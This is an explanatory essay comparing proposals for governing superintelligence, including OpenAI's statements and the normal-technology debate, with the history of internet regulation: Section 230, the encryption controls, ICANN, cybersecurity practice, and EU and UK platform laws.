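# Does superintelligence need different governance from the internet?

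## What is the claim, and what would count as different governance?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in most intellectual work. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether it would need its own laws and institutions, or whether the methods used to govern earlier technologies, such as the internet, would be enough. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* makes a short case for separate treatment. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three leaders of the company behind ChatGPT, published the post on 22 May 2023.

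They judged the risks of 2023's AI "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and said society's likely ways of handling those risks seemed appropriate. In their view, companies and open-source projects should stay free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. Above it, they expected systems more powerful than any existing technology. These would need "special treatment and coordination" because of the possibility of existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival or its whole future. Given that possibility, they wrote, "we can't just be reactive". They gave nuclear energy and synthetic biology as precedents.

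The special treatment had three parts. Leading developers would coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing on a yearly limit to the growth of capability. An international authority, modeled on the one for nuclear energy, would inspect the largest efforts. And researchers would have to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which the three men called an open question. They wanted to exempt weaker systems because they feared that holding ordinary AI to similar standards would "water down the focus" on the systems that worried them. They did not propose to stop the work, which they thought would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then.

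So the claim is conditional, and much depends on where the threshold is set. In its post, OpenAI suggested a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, the computing power used to train a model, but gave no figure. In law, a compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. Its main advantage is that inspectors can measure computation, but two models trained with the same amount can differ in capability. A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger but harder to measure.

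The meaning of "superintelligence" is also a little unclear. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever defined it as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means, roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities. But the AI they thought conceivable within ten years was more modest. It would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. Someone could want special governance for the first kind of AI but accept ordinary law for the second.

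### The terms

The term "AI" covers far more than the systems in dispute. US federal law defines it as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, a definition that includes spam filters.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Because newer models overtake older ones, someone has to keep deciding which models qualify. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes one approach, a voluntary American framework under which the National Security Agency is to classify new models with a secret benchmark. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run or alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies, which matters for nonproliferation, meaning policy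 that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI.

US federal agencies have been under orders since September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the new term has exactly the same legal scope as the old one (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Statutes keep the older wording for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name*. A federal document about "Super Intelligence" may therefore be about ordinary software such as a spam filter. In the technology industry, "superintelligence", usually written as one word, still means an intellect beyond human abilities, and the argument about special governance concerns only this meaning.

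### Three senses of "different"

People who call for different governance may want different instruments, institutions or timing. An argument for one of these is not enough to justify the others.

Instruments are the kinds of rule. Prior rules are conditions that a developer must meet before building, using or releasing a system, such as licences and mandatory tests. After-the-fact rules respond once harm has occurred, through fines or suits for damages. Makers of medicines have worked under prior rules for decades. Such rules seem unusual only in comparison with software, where companies routinely release products with known faults and fix them as users complain.

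Institutions are the bodies that write and enforce the rules. A government could assign the testing of frontier models to an existing agency, create a new one, or admit inspectors from an international body. OpenAI imagined building up to an international agency in stages. Companies would first adopt some of the agency's future requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into force.

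Timing concerns whether a society acts before or after someone demonstrates the harm. It is easy to confuse with the choice of instrument, since both involve a "before" and an "after". But a licence comes before the release of a particular product, while early action comes before the first proven harm of a whole technology. A parliament can therefore adopt prior rules late, by introducing licences after a disaster, or after-the-fact rules early, by passing a liability law for AI before anything has gone wrong.

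Most combinations are coherent. One person may want compulsory tests for frontier models but see no need for a new agency to run them. Another may trust liability alone but want the law ready this year. A third could support international inspection in principle but think no government should pay for it until a frontier model has done serious damage. In 2023 OpenAI drew an unusually sharp line, supporting all three departures above the threshold and none below it.

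### Four approaches to a new technology

Lawyers had classified these choices before the argument about superintelligence reached governments. In *Resilience*, a law review article on emerging technologies, Marchant and Stevens (2017) sorted the available approaches by whether they work before or after harm, and by whether they are permissive, letting the technology go ahead, or prohibitive.

| Approach | When it works | Stance | Method |
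|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Permissive | Estimate the risk from evidence, then reduce it to an acceptable level |
| Precaution | Before harm | Prohibitive | Hold the technology back until its backers show that it is safe |
| Liability | After harm | Prohibitive | Make those responsible pay for the damage |
| Resilience | After harm | Permissive | Limit the damage and recover quickly |

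Marchant and Stevens use a new chemical to illustrate risk analysis. Laboratories test it on cells and animals, models predict its toxicity from its structure, and a regulator gets a reasonable estimate of the danger. The estimate is only as good as the data and assumptions behind it. For furans and dioxins, two families of toxic compounds, applying different assumptions to the same experiments can yield results that differ by a factor of 1,600. The models may not work at all for a really new kind of material, and some risks are missed because nobody thinks to look for them.

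Marchant and Stevens chose research that makes a bird flu virus more contagious as their example for precaution. Such work might teach scientists how to respond to a natural outbreak, but an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible, so laboratories should do it only under the strictest safeguards, if at all. They objected to precaution as a general policy because it is vague. Most of its supporters have resisted specifying how much evidence of danger should trigger precautions, or how much evidence of safety should lift them. Supporters also tend to leave out the benefits lost by going without a useful technology.

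Liability is well suited to crashes involving self-driving cars. Injured people receive compensation, manufacturers have a financial reason to build safer cars, and a technology that probably saves lives overall stays on the road. Liability fails where victims cannot prove what caused their injury, or where the company has no money left. It can also come far too late. Hundreds of thousands of workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after exposure to asbestos. Marchant and Stevens concluded that no award could make up for this and that prevention would have been much better.

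Resilience is a society's capacity to limit harm, absorb it and recover from it, whatever its source. A resilient electricity network, for example, loses few households in a storm and reconnects them quickly. Resilience fits the "after harm" row of the table less neatly than liability does, because people have to install the backup lines, monitoring and emergency switches before the storm. Its advantage is that nobody needs to predict exactly what will go wrong.

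Marchant and Stevens thought AI should be governed through resilience. They considered the risk of a superintelligence destroying humanity too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up the benefits of AI. They expected monitoring to catch real dangers early, and thought "kill switches" could disable a harmful application. But this was a judgement about the facts of 2017, and a principle in the same article could reverse it. They held that the case for precaution becomes much stronger where the likely risks are serious and irreversible, though strong resilience measures reduce the need for it. Under their framework, how to treat superintelligence therefore depends on how near the danger is, whether a society could recover from it, and how good the defences are.

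### OpenAI's two schools of thought

By late 2025, OpenAI no longer simply said that superintelligence requires special treatment. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published on 6 November, described two schools of thought. One sees AI as a "normal technology" that will progress as earlier technological revolutions did, from the printing press to the internet. On this view, people and institutions will have a chance to adapt, and the conventional tools of public policy should work. Policy should then promote innovation, protect the privacy of conversations with AI and defend against misuse.

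The other school expects superintelligence to develop and spread at unprecedented speed. OpenAI concluded that if society cannot adapt to such a technology in the normal way, typical regulation will probably not achieve much either. Developers would instead have to work closely with the executive branches and specialist agencies of several countries, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

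This argument makes some sense, because regulation is one of the ways a society adapts, and a technology that changes too fast for schools and employers can also change too fast for legislators. Legislators have to notice a problem, agree on a text and fund an agency, and courts then spend years deciding what the text means. But the argument applies mainly to rules that governments write in response to events. A licence requirement already in force when progress accelerates does not have to be drafted in a hurry, though it may fit the new systems badly because it was based on predictions. OpenAI's reasoning therefore supports doubt about late regulation, which could as easily be a reason to start early. The company also has an interest in the matter. In the same statement, it asked that most developers, and almost all uses of current AI, face minimal new regulation, and it objected to a patchwork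 of rules from fifty American states.

In its later statement, OpenAI proposed fewer formal controls than in its 2023 post, leaving out licences and an inspecting authority. It suggested instead that the leading laboratories agree on shared safety principles, and compared the process to the one that produced building codes and fire standards. OpenAI still called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic, wrote that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to control them, and raised the possibility of slowing the whole field as it nears recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI.

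The range of AI that OpenAI would exempt from special governance has grown with the technology. In 2023 it included the chatbots of that time. In 2025 OpenAI wanted AI "at around today's capability levels" to spread everywhere, although it said the best systems could already outperform the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions and seemed closer to 80% than to 20% of the way to an AI researcher. This does not contradict the 2023 post, which never specified the threshold. But a threshold that always stays just above current products would never restrict any developer.

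OpenAI wanted an "AI resilience ecosystem" whichever school was right, and modelled it on cybersecurity. Encryption, technical standards, monitoring and emergency response teams together, rather than any single law or company, reduced the internet's risks to a level people could live with. If both schools want such defences, they disagree about whether the defences would be enough.

### The two views

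The special-treatment view holds that superintelligence needs rules, institutions and preparation unlike those used for the internet. Its supporters argue that some failures could be irreversible, so society could not rely on its usual method of learning from accidents. Many also expect little warning. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by members of both camps in 2025, says the *AI 2027* camp expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI systems automate AI research. That camp accepts that much of this is uncertain, but AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that a society may put off preparing for a risk because it is speculative or not yet immediate.

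The normal-technology view holds that governments should meet AI, however transformative, with improved versions of familiar tools. Electricity was a "normal" technology in this sense. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who speak for this view in the Asterisk article, expect gradual, year-on-year improvement, as earlier innovations brought. They argue that a new capability changes little until firms, public bodies and households use it, and that this diffusion is slow enough for institutions to learn from what goes wrong. They would put the effort into resilience. They think drastic measures against a superintelligence that may never arrive could concentrate power and weaken the defences society needs against the AI it already has.

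## How were the internet and social media governed?

People who contrast superintelligence with the internet are usually thinking of the hands-off American policy of the 1990s. The United States let anyone start an online service without permission, protected services from most lawsuits over their users' posts, and left technical decisions largely to engineers. Binding duties for large platforms came much later, mostly from Europe. Even in the 1990s, however, US officials tried to restrict strong encryption and bomb-making instructions, and Congress twice made it a crime to expose children to sexual material online.

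### Section 230

Before 1996, American courts did not agree on how to treat a company that carried other people's words. A publisher such as a newspaper is liable for a libel it prints, while a bookshop is liable only if it knew, or should have known, what was in the book. In 1991 a federal court compared the online service CompuServe to a bookshop, because CompuServe did not review what it carried. In 1995 a New York court treated another service, Prodigy, as a publisher, because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A company could therefore lower its legal risk by not moderating abusive posts.

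Congress removed this incentive with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which became law on 8 February 1996. Its text in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It protects services from liability for removing, in good faith, material that they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Congress also declared a policy of keeping the online market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

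The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that a court dismisses a claim if the defendant is a provider or user of an online service, the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of information, and someone else supplied that information. For example, if a customer posts a false accusation against a restaurant on a review site, the owner can sue the customer but not the site, unless the site's staff wrote the accusation or contributed materially to what made it unlawful. Most courts that had considered recommendation algorithms by 2024 protected them too, as long as the algorithms treated the disputed content like any other.

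A federal appeals court established this broad reading in 1997. Anonymous messages on America Online had advertised T-shirts mocking the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the messages, received many abusive calls and sued the company for removing them too slowly. He lost because the court held that deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content is a publisher's work, which Section 230 protects. Johnson and Castro (2021), in *The Exceptions to Section 230*, note that the precedent protects services even when they knowingly distribute illegal material from others. This gave online services a stronger defence than the bookshop had.

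The shield does not cover federal criminal prosecutions, intellectual property claims or, since a 2018 amendment, certain claims over sex trafficking. Under a 1998 law, a company that hosts users' files keeps its protection from copyright claims only if it removes infringing material once the owner complains.

The rest of the Communications Decency Act was much less permissive. It made sending indecent material to minors online a crime, but the Supreme Court struck down that ban in 1997 because it also suppressed lawful speech between adults. In 1998 Congress passed another law, with penalties of up to $50,000 in fines and six months in prison for material harmful to minors on commercial websites. Courts blocked it before it took effect, though it remains in the U.S. Code. The American internet was therefore permissive partly because judges applied the constitutional guarantee of free speech.

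### The 1997 Framework

On 1 July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principle, as the web standards body W3C (1997) quoted it in a sympathetic response, was "The private sector should lead." Governments should encourage industry to regulate itself and let buyers and sellers make their own agreements. Any laws that commerce needed should be simple, predictable and minimal. The administration also listed measures it feared from other governments and wanted to pre-empt: new taxes and duties, limits on the type of information people could send, control over technical standards, price regulation and licensing requirements.

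Much of the administration's argument was about speed. It said business models had to change so fast that regulations were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially rules for one particular technology. It also warned against assuming that sixty years of telephone, radio and television regulation suited the internet. The internet therefore also received special treatment, with fewer rules than older media had. OpenAI's 2025 statement started from a similar premise about speed but argued for closer cooperation between developers and governments.

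The administration advised waiting on most subjects. It said electronic payments were changing too quickly for detailed rules, so officials should watch the experiments case by case. It also said filtering software could let parents block what they disliked, which would make broadcast-style content rules unnecessary. It wanted companies to write their own privacy codes but said it would reconsider if these failed. It was particularly worried about firms that gathered information from children. Congress acted on that concern the next year by passing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires a parent's consent before a website collects personal data from a child under 13.

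But the administration wanted government to act in some areas. It sought stronger copyright and patent treaties, supported government action against fraud, and promoted encryption with keys the authorities could recover.

Clinton directed the heads of federal agencies to let the Framework's principles guide their future actions on electronic commerce (White House, *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997). This committed the executive branch, but the Framework was not a statute, so Congress, the courts and the states remained free to do something else. In a later report, the Clinton administration judged the principles durable and increasingly accepted around the world, though it was assessing its own policy.

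### Standards and names without a treaty

The US Defense Department paid for research on TCP/IP, the rules by which separate networks exchange data, and the National Science Foundation managed a national backbone network until 1995, when private operators took over. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) writes that the government funded the internet, was one of its first customers, and then deliberately gave up control of it.

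Many of the internet's core standards come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open association of engineers. Someone publishes a proposal, anyone may comment, and a working group revises the text until its chairs judge that the group has reached "rough consensus", without a formal vote. The results appear in a public series called Requests for Comments. The standards are voluntary, but companies follow them because a product that doesn't may not work with everybody else's.

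Governments have no veto in this process. Vermeer recounts that the US government once asked the IETF to change its protocols so that authorities could more easily get lawful access to communications. The engineers refused, arguing that the change would weaken security, reduce privacy and burden developers.

Names need more central control than protocols do, because two organisations cannot both have the same web address. The Framework left the future of the naming system to a working group under the Commerce Department, with a preference for a private solution. In 1998 a Californian nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), took over the system. It coordinates the master list of top-level domains such as .com, and governs mainly through contracts with the companies that run these domains and the registrars that sell names in them. Customers accept the rules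 when they register. Since 1999 the contracts have sent many trademark disputes to private panels, much as the Clinton White House had suggested.

Governments advise ICANN through a committee, but for ICANN's first 18 years the US had a stronger position than the others because its Commerce Department held a contract to oversee the central naming functions. That contract ended in October 2016. The system worked without a treaty partly because a single government backed it. Its scope was also narrow, since neither the IETF nor ICANN decides whether a website is safe, honest or good for children.

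### Two attempts to restrict digital knowledge

Strong encryption was a government monopoly until the 1970s. Then academics funded by the National Science Foundation invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Vermeer describes how the National Security Agency (NSA) tried and failed to stop the funding. The agency then warned a society of engineers that a symposium on cryptography would violate arms export rules. After bad publicity and hearings in Congress, it tried talking to the academics. From 1979, the two sides reached a workable agreement on when officials could review research and how far that review could go.

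The agreement broke down when commercial demand arrived. The government classed encryption products as munitions, and companies had to submit them to a national security review before selling them abroad. Products above a certain strength failed the review unless they allowed for key escrow, which reserves a decryption key for authorised officials. American firms therefore sold weaker "export-grade" versions to foreigners. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip for telephones, whose keys two federal agencies would hold. That year it also began a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, a programmer whose free encryption software, PGP, had spread abroad after its release in 1991. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. Meanwhile, protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of an encryption algorithm.

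In 1996, a National Research Council study concluded that the advantages of widespread cryptography outweighed the disadvantages. The administration still promoted key recovery in the Framework a year later, but court rulings, legislation and executive decisions had removed most of the export controls by 2000.

Vermeer thinks the controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, though determined users, including those who most worried the security agencies, could get it anyway. Some evidence suggests that American software firms lost sales to foreign competitors. The export-grade option also stayed in technical standards long after anyone needed it, and in 2015 and again in 2023 researchers found dangerous flaws that stemmed from it. The controls were meant to protect national security, but they left the country's own systems weaker and made the NSA lose the trust it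 had won in 1979. Officials kept seeking secret or compulsory access to encrypted messages by other means.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan tell the story of a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced in 1995, after the Oklahoma City attack. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information online about making bombs. Read literally, that might have covered a chemistry lesson. In 1997 the Justice Department reported to Congress that libraries and bookshops already stocked such instructions, and recommended a narrower offence that would respect free speech.

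The law Congress passed in 1999 punishes people who teach or distribute bomb-making instructions intending that someone use them in a violent federal crime, or who give them to a person they know is planning one. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The instructions themselves stayed legal. Such a law does not depend on stopping copies, which the encryption controls had tried and largely failed to do. But it doesn't protect people when a bomber finds instructions that somebody else posted innocently.

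### How cybersecurity grew

The defences that OpenAI now wants to copy for AI grew piecemeal, usually after an attack. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a graduate student, disabled thousands of computers. Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Companies and other countries set up their own teams. In 1995 the browser maker Netscape began paying outsiders for reporting flaws, an early "bug bounty". In 1999 the nonprofit MITRE started a public list that gives each known flaw a standard number, so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning refers to. In 2003, a year of destructive worms, Microsoft began releasing its security fixes on a regular monthly schedule.

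Today a researcher who finds a software flaw normally reports it privately to the software's maker, and may collect a bounty. The maker writes a patch, often under a deadline of about 90 days, after which the researcher may publish the details. Emergency teams and security firms then urge users to install the patch. Publication helps defenders check their own systems, but it also shows attackers where to look, so users' safety depends heavily on how quickly they install the patch. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals and companies in many countries, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

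In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan stress that none of this required limits on access to computers or the internet. One of their examples is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software large amounts of malformed input until something breaks. Anyone can download fuzzers and similar tools, which have long found flaws on a scale that no human can match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because a software maker has deeper access to its own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful, with fifteen-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping and search websites, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

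Some laws and contracts covered computer security. The United States made breaking into computers a federal crime in the 1980s, and since 2003 California has required companies to tell residents when hackers steal certain personal data. Card companies imposed security standards on shops by contract. But for decades software makers could release insecure products without anyone's approval, and their licence terms usually disclaimed responsibility for the damage.

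### The European and British laws

The European Union never relied on self-regulation for personal data as much as the United States did. Its 1995 Data Protection Directive banned sending personal data to countries with weaker protection, and the Clinton White House worried in the Framework that this ban would obstruct trade. The EU replaced the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it adopted in 2016 and began to apply in May 2018. The GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or track their behaviour there.

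To process personal data under the GDPR, an organisation needs one of six legal grounds, of which consent is the best known. People can ask an organisation to show them their data, correct it and, in some circumstances, delete it. As adopted, the regulation gave organisations 72 hours to report a breach to the authorities unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

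The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, keeps a liability shield for companies that host users' posts, but on stricter terms than Section 230. A host loses protection if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly, so someone in Zeran's position would have had a better case. The act does not let governments require companies to monitor everything that users post. Platforms must provide a way to report illegal content, give reasons when they remove something, and let users appeal.

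Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have heavier duties. Each year they must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections, children and public health, then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. Breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, mainly regulates services' systems rather than individual posts. Companies must assess how people could use their service for illegal purposes or how it could harm children, and take proportionate steps to prevent this. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice, and a company that follows them counts as complying. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It began enforcing the duties on illegal content in March 2025 and most of those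 on children's safety that July. The act also revived the dispute over encryption by letting Ofcom make services scan private messages for child abuse material. Ministers told Parliament in 2023 that Ofcom would not use this power until technology could scan messages without breaking privacy.

### American lawsuits over design

The United States has no general law of this kind, but plaintiffs have found a claim that may escape Section 230. They blame a platform's design rather than any particular post, and argue that companies built their products to keep children hooked. The companies reply that Section 230 covers these claims too. After a Los Angeles jury awarded a young woman $6 million from Meta and Google, Meta argued that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The judge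 disagreed, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported in June. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

Thirty years after Congress passed Section 230, its effect on product design is still uncertain. A federal appeals court could have settled the question in August 2026, when it let some 2,400 similar suits continue. It ruled only that the companies had appealed too early and would have to wait until after the trials, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026).

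State governments used other laws. Twenty-nine of them accused Meta of breaking the 1998 act on children's data, and many also relied on their own consumer-protection statutes (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). In late August, a week into the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. It also promised changes for young users of Facebook and Instagram, including a hard cap on daily use, no push notifications in school hours, stronger age checks and limits on "like" counts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). These changes resemble a regulator's rules, but they apply to only one company.

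Congress has found it harder to agree. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a child-safety package by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The package left out a "duty of care", which would oblige platforms to take reasonable steps against specified harms and which leading senators considered essential. A Senate committee unanimously approved its own bill in August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). In mid-November senators were still hoping to use the annual defence bill to pass a separate measure, which would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

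### How long the laws took

The table counts from the year of public launch to the year legislators adopted the law. For social media, it uses Facebook's launch in 2004.

| Technology and subject | Public launch | First major binding law | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software (PGP), exports from the US | 1991 | Arms Export Control Act, 1976 | None, as the law was older |
| World Wide Web, personal data in the EU | 1991 | Data Protection Directive, 1995 | 4 |
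| World Wide Web, children's data in the US | 1991 | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, 1998 | 7 |
| Social media, general duties in the EU | 2004 | Digital Services Act, 2022 | 18 |
| Social media, general duties in the UK | 2004 | Online Safety Act, 2023 | 19 |

The delay for European privacy law is four years if it is measured to the 1995 directive, but 25 years if it is measured to the GDPR. The 1995 directive did apply to websites, but the European Commission proposed it in 1990, before the web was public, with ordinary databases in mind. The delays for social media are also a little uncertain, because Facebook admitted only students at first and did not open to the general public until 2006, and Germany passed its own law on illegal posts in 2017, five years before the EU acted.

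### One internet, several kinds of rule

In the United States, the EU and Britain, nobody has needed a licence to build a website or a social network. An EU directive of 2000 forbids member states to require prior authorisation for online services. China has required commercial websites to obtain a government licence since 2000, so the absence of licensing elsewhere was a policy choice rather than a necessary feature of the technology.

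Western rules mostly govern what companies and people do with the technology, such as hosting posts, collecting data or breaking into computers. Enforcement usually follows a breach or an injury, but a growing number of rules require checks beforehand. The GDPR requires organisations to assess the impact of high-risk processing before starting it, and to consult the regulator if they cannot reduce the risk. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on systemic risks. The Online Safety Act has a similar rule for significant changes to a service. Under all three laws, the company normally does its own assessment and proceeds without waiting for approval. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 goes further by making security a condition of selling connected products, including software, with outside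 assessment for some of the riskier ones.

The differences between the regimes are just as large. Encryption exporters faced an official review before they could sell abroad, while the White House was advising other governments against licensing. American law protects a platform that leaves up a libel after a complaint, but European law may not. A proposal to govern AI "like the internet" could therefore mean immunity from most lawsuits, or yearly audits and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

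## What does the internet's record teach about regulating early?

On 16 May 2023, six days before OpenAI published its post on superintelligence, Sam Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and should act on AI before the dangers became real. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, recalled that Congress had used Section 230 to absolve a young industry of liability. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, and told Senator Lindsey Graham that Section 230 was not the right framework for AI.

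Opponents of early regulation cite the same history. They credit the internet's growth to governments that mostly held back, and argue that heavy rules kept some products from being built. Each side tends to draw its evidence from a different decade. Engineers chose the internet's protocols in the 1970s, Facebook reached its first users in 2004, and the GDPR took effect in 2018.

### Could anyone have secured the early internet?

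After vetoing a bill on frontier models in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), uses the internet as a warning. Engineers designed the internet's first protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another. Those protocols stayed in place when the network opened to everybody, and by then they were hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues think governments missed an earlier chance to build in security.

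Much of Bommasani and colleagues' evidence concerns the Morris worm of 1988. They cite a 1976 article that listed 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and blamed the complexity and disorganisation of operating systems. Twelve years after the article, the worm compromised 5–10% of all machines on the internet within a day, although its author, Robert Morris, only meant to count them. They write that researchers had identified the weaknesses "decades earlier", but that officials had responded to one incident at a time. A court sentenced Morris to probation, a fine and community service, but the weaknesses remained.

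They estimate that consumers now lose 0.9–4.1% of GDP a year. In an American economy of about $29 trillion, that is roughly $260 billion to $1.2 trillion, but in the previous sentence they put the national cost at "millions of dollars annually". Neither figure separates losses caused by the internet's early design from those caused by careless users, badly written software or the amount of money that now moves online.

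When the draft came out in March 2025, Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, called this history anachronistic in a review for the Internet Governance Project. He placed the supposed opportunity around 1975, six years before engineers defined the Internet Protocol and 15 years before the public could use the network. "Decades" before the worm would mean 1968 or earlier, when nobody was yet working on an internet. If operating systems were the weak point in 1976, a regulator would have had to control the design of computers as well as networks.

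Mueller argues more generally that people discover what a transformative technology does to society only by using it. He thinks regulators can anticipate at most three or four years ahead, and must otherwise respond to problems as they arise. His example of trying to plan ahead is OSI, a family of networking standards that official international committees developed with government support. From 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy products that supported OSI, but TCP/IP already worked and was widely adopted instead. Mueller thinks official control of the internet would have helped telephone companies protect their revenue, authoritarian governments keep out information, and copyright owners restrict file transfers.

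OSI is good evidence that governments can back the wrong standard. It is weaker evidence about security, because keeping attackers out was not its main purpose. Engineers in the 1970s also knew more about security than Mueller acknowledges. A Defense Department task force described the weaknesses of shared computers in 1970. In 1973 Robert Metcalfe, an inventor of the Ethernet networking system, warned his colleagues that people on the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, were using passwords that outsiders could easily guess. Fifteen years later, the Morris worm guessed passwords and exploited faults in programs on the machines it attacked, so a more secure network protocol would not have been enough to stop it.

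Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, has said that he worked with the NSA on a secure version of the internet in the 1970s but could not share it with his colleagues because it used classified technology. So some of the security the internet lacked already existed in secret. But hardly anyone had reason to expect that a research network would one day carry bank payments and hospital records. Vermeer similarly writes in his RAND study that the internet's developers worried about privacy and information security almost from the start, but that the risks to human safety and national security were largely unforeseen.

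Bommasani and colleagues did not answer Mueller in the final version of June 2025. They summarised more than 60 comments on the draft without naming the critics, including complaints that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and oil companies were, and that other historical cases would have been useful. They kept the phrase "decades earlier" and put more emphasis on building safety into early designs. They had promised to focus on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, but for the internet they named no rule, agency or date that would have done so.

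This is a serious gap in the history, but it matters less for the policies they recommend, which are publishing safety information, testing by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. A state can adopt all of these without predicting how people will use AI in thirty years. Mueller himself welcomed the idea of legal protection for outside researchers who test models.

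His objection also excuses delay only when legislators did not see a harm coming. Much of the delay over social media came after they had seen the harm, because they could not agree on what to do. Germany passed a law on illegal posts in 2017, whereas Congress was still arguing about a duty of care in 2026, three years after Blumenthal's hearing.

### Shared norms and things that cannot be locked up

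Vermeer compared the governance of the internet with that of nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering. His judgements are in the table.

| Technology | Serious safety or security risk | High barriers to entry | Physical parts that officials can control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly successful |
| Internet | No | Falling over time | Yes | Mostly successful |
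| Encryption | Yes | No | No | A cautionary tale |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes | Success in 1975, failure in 2018 |

Physical objects were much easier to govern than knowledge. In 1946 the United States banned exchanging information with other nations about the industrial use of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. Controls worked better on uranium, plutonium, weapons tests and missiles, all of which inspectors or instruments can detect. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever built or acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up. Officials had little to inspect in the case of encryption, because the product was mathematics and software.

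The other lesson concerns norms, or shared expectations about what people in a field may do. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that modified microbes might spread and cause cancer. Leading scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume under specific restrictions. US guidelines included much of what they recommended, and officials relaxed the rules with experience within a few years.

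Asilomar partly counts against Mueller's argument, because scientists there agreed on restrictions against a hazard nobody had observed, in the year he considers far too early for internet security. But it also fits his limit of three or four years, since the experiments were already possible and the questions were narrow and technical.

Norms held less well once more people and money were involved, as the collapse of the NSA's agreement with academic cryptographers showed. Public warnings and his country's regulations did not stop a Chinese scientist from editing the DNA of embryos, and in 2018 he announced that babies had been born from them. He went to prison for three years. Other researchers knew about the project and did not stop it. When scientists then called for a worldwide moratorium, several leading colleagues opposed it, partly because the dispute was now about ethics as well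 as safety.

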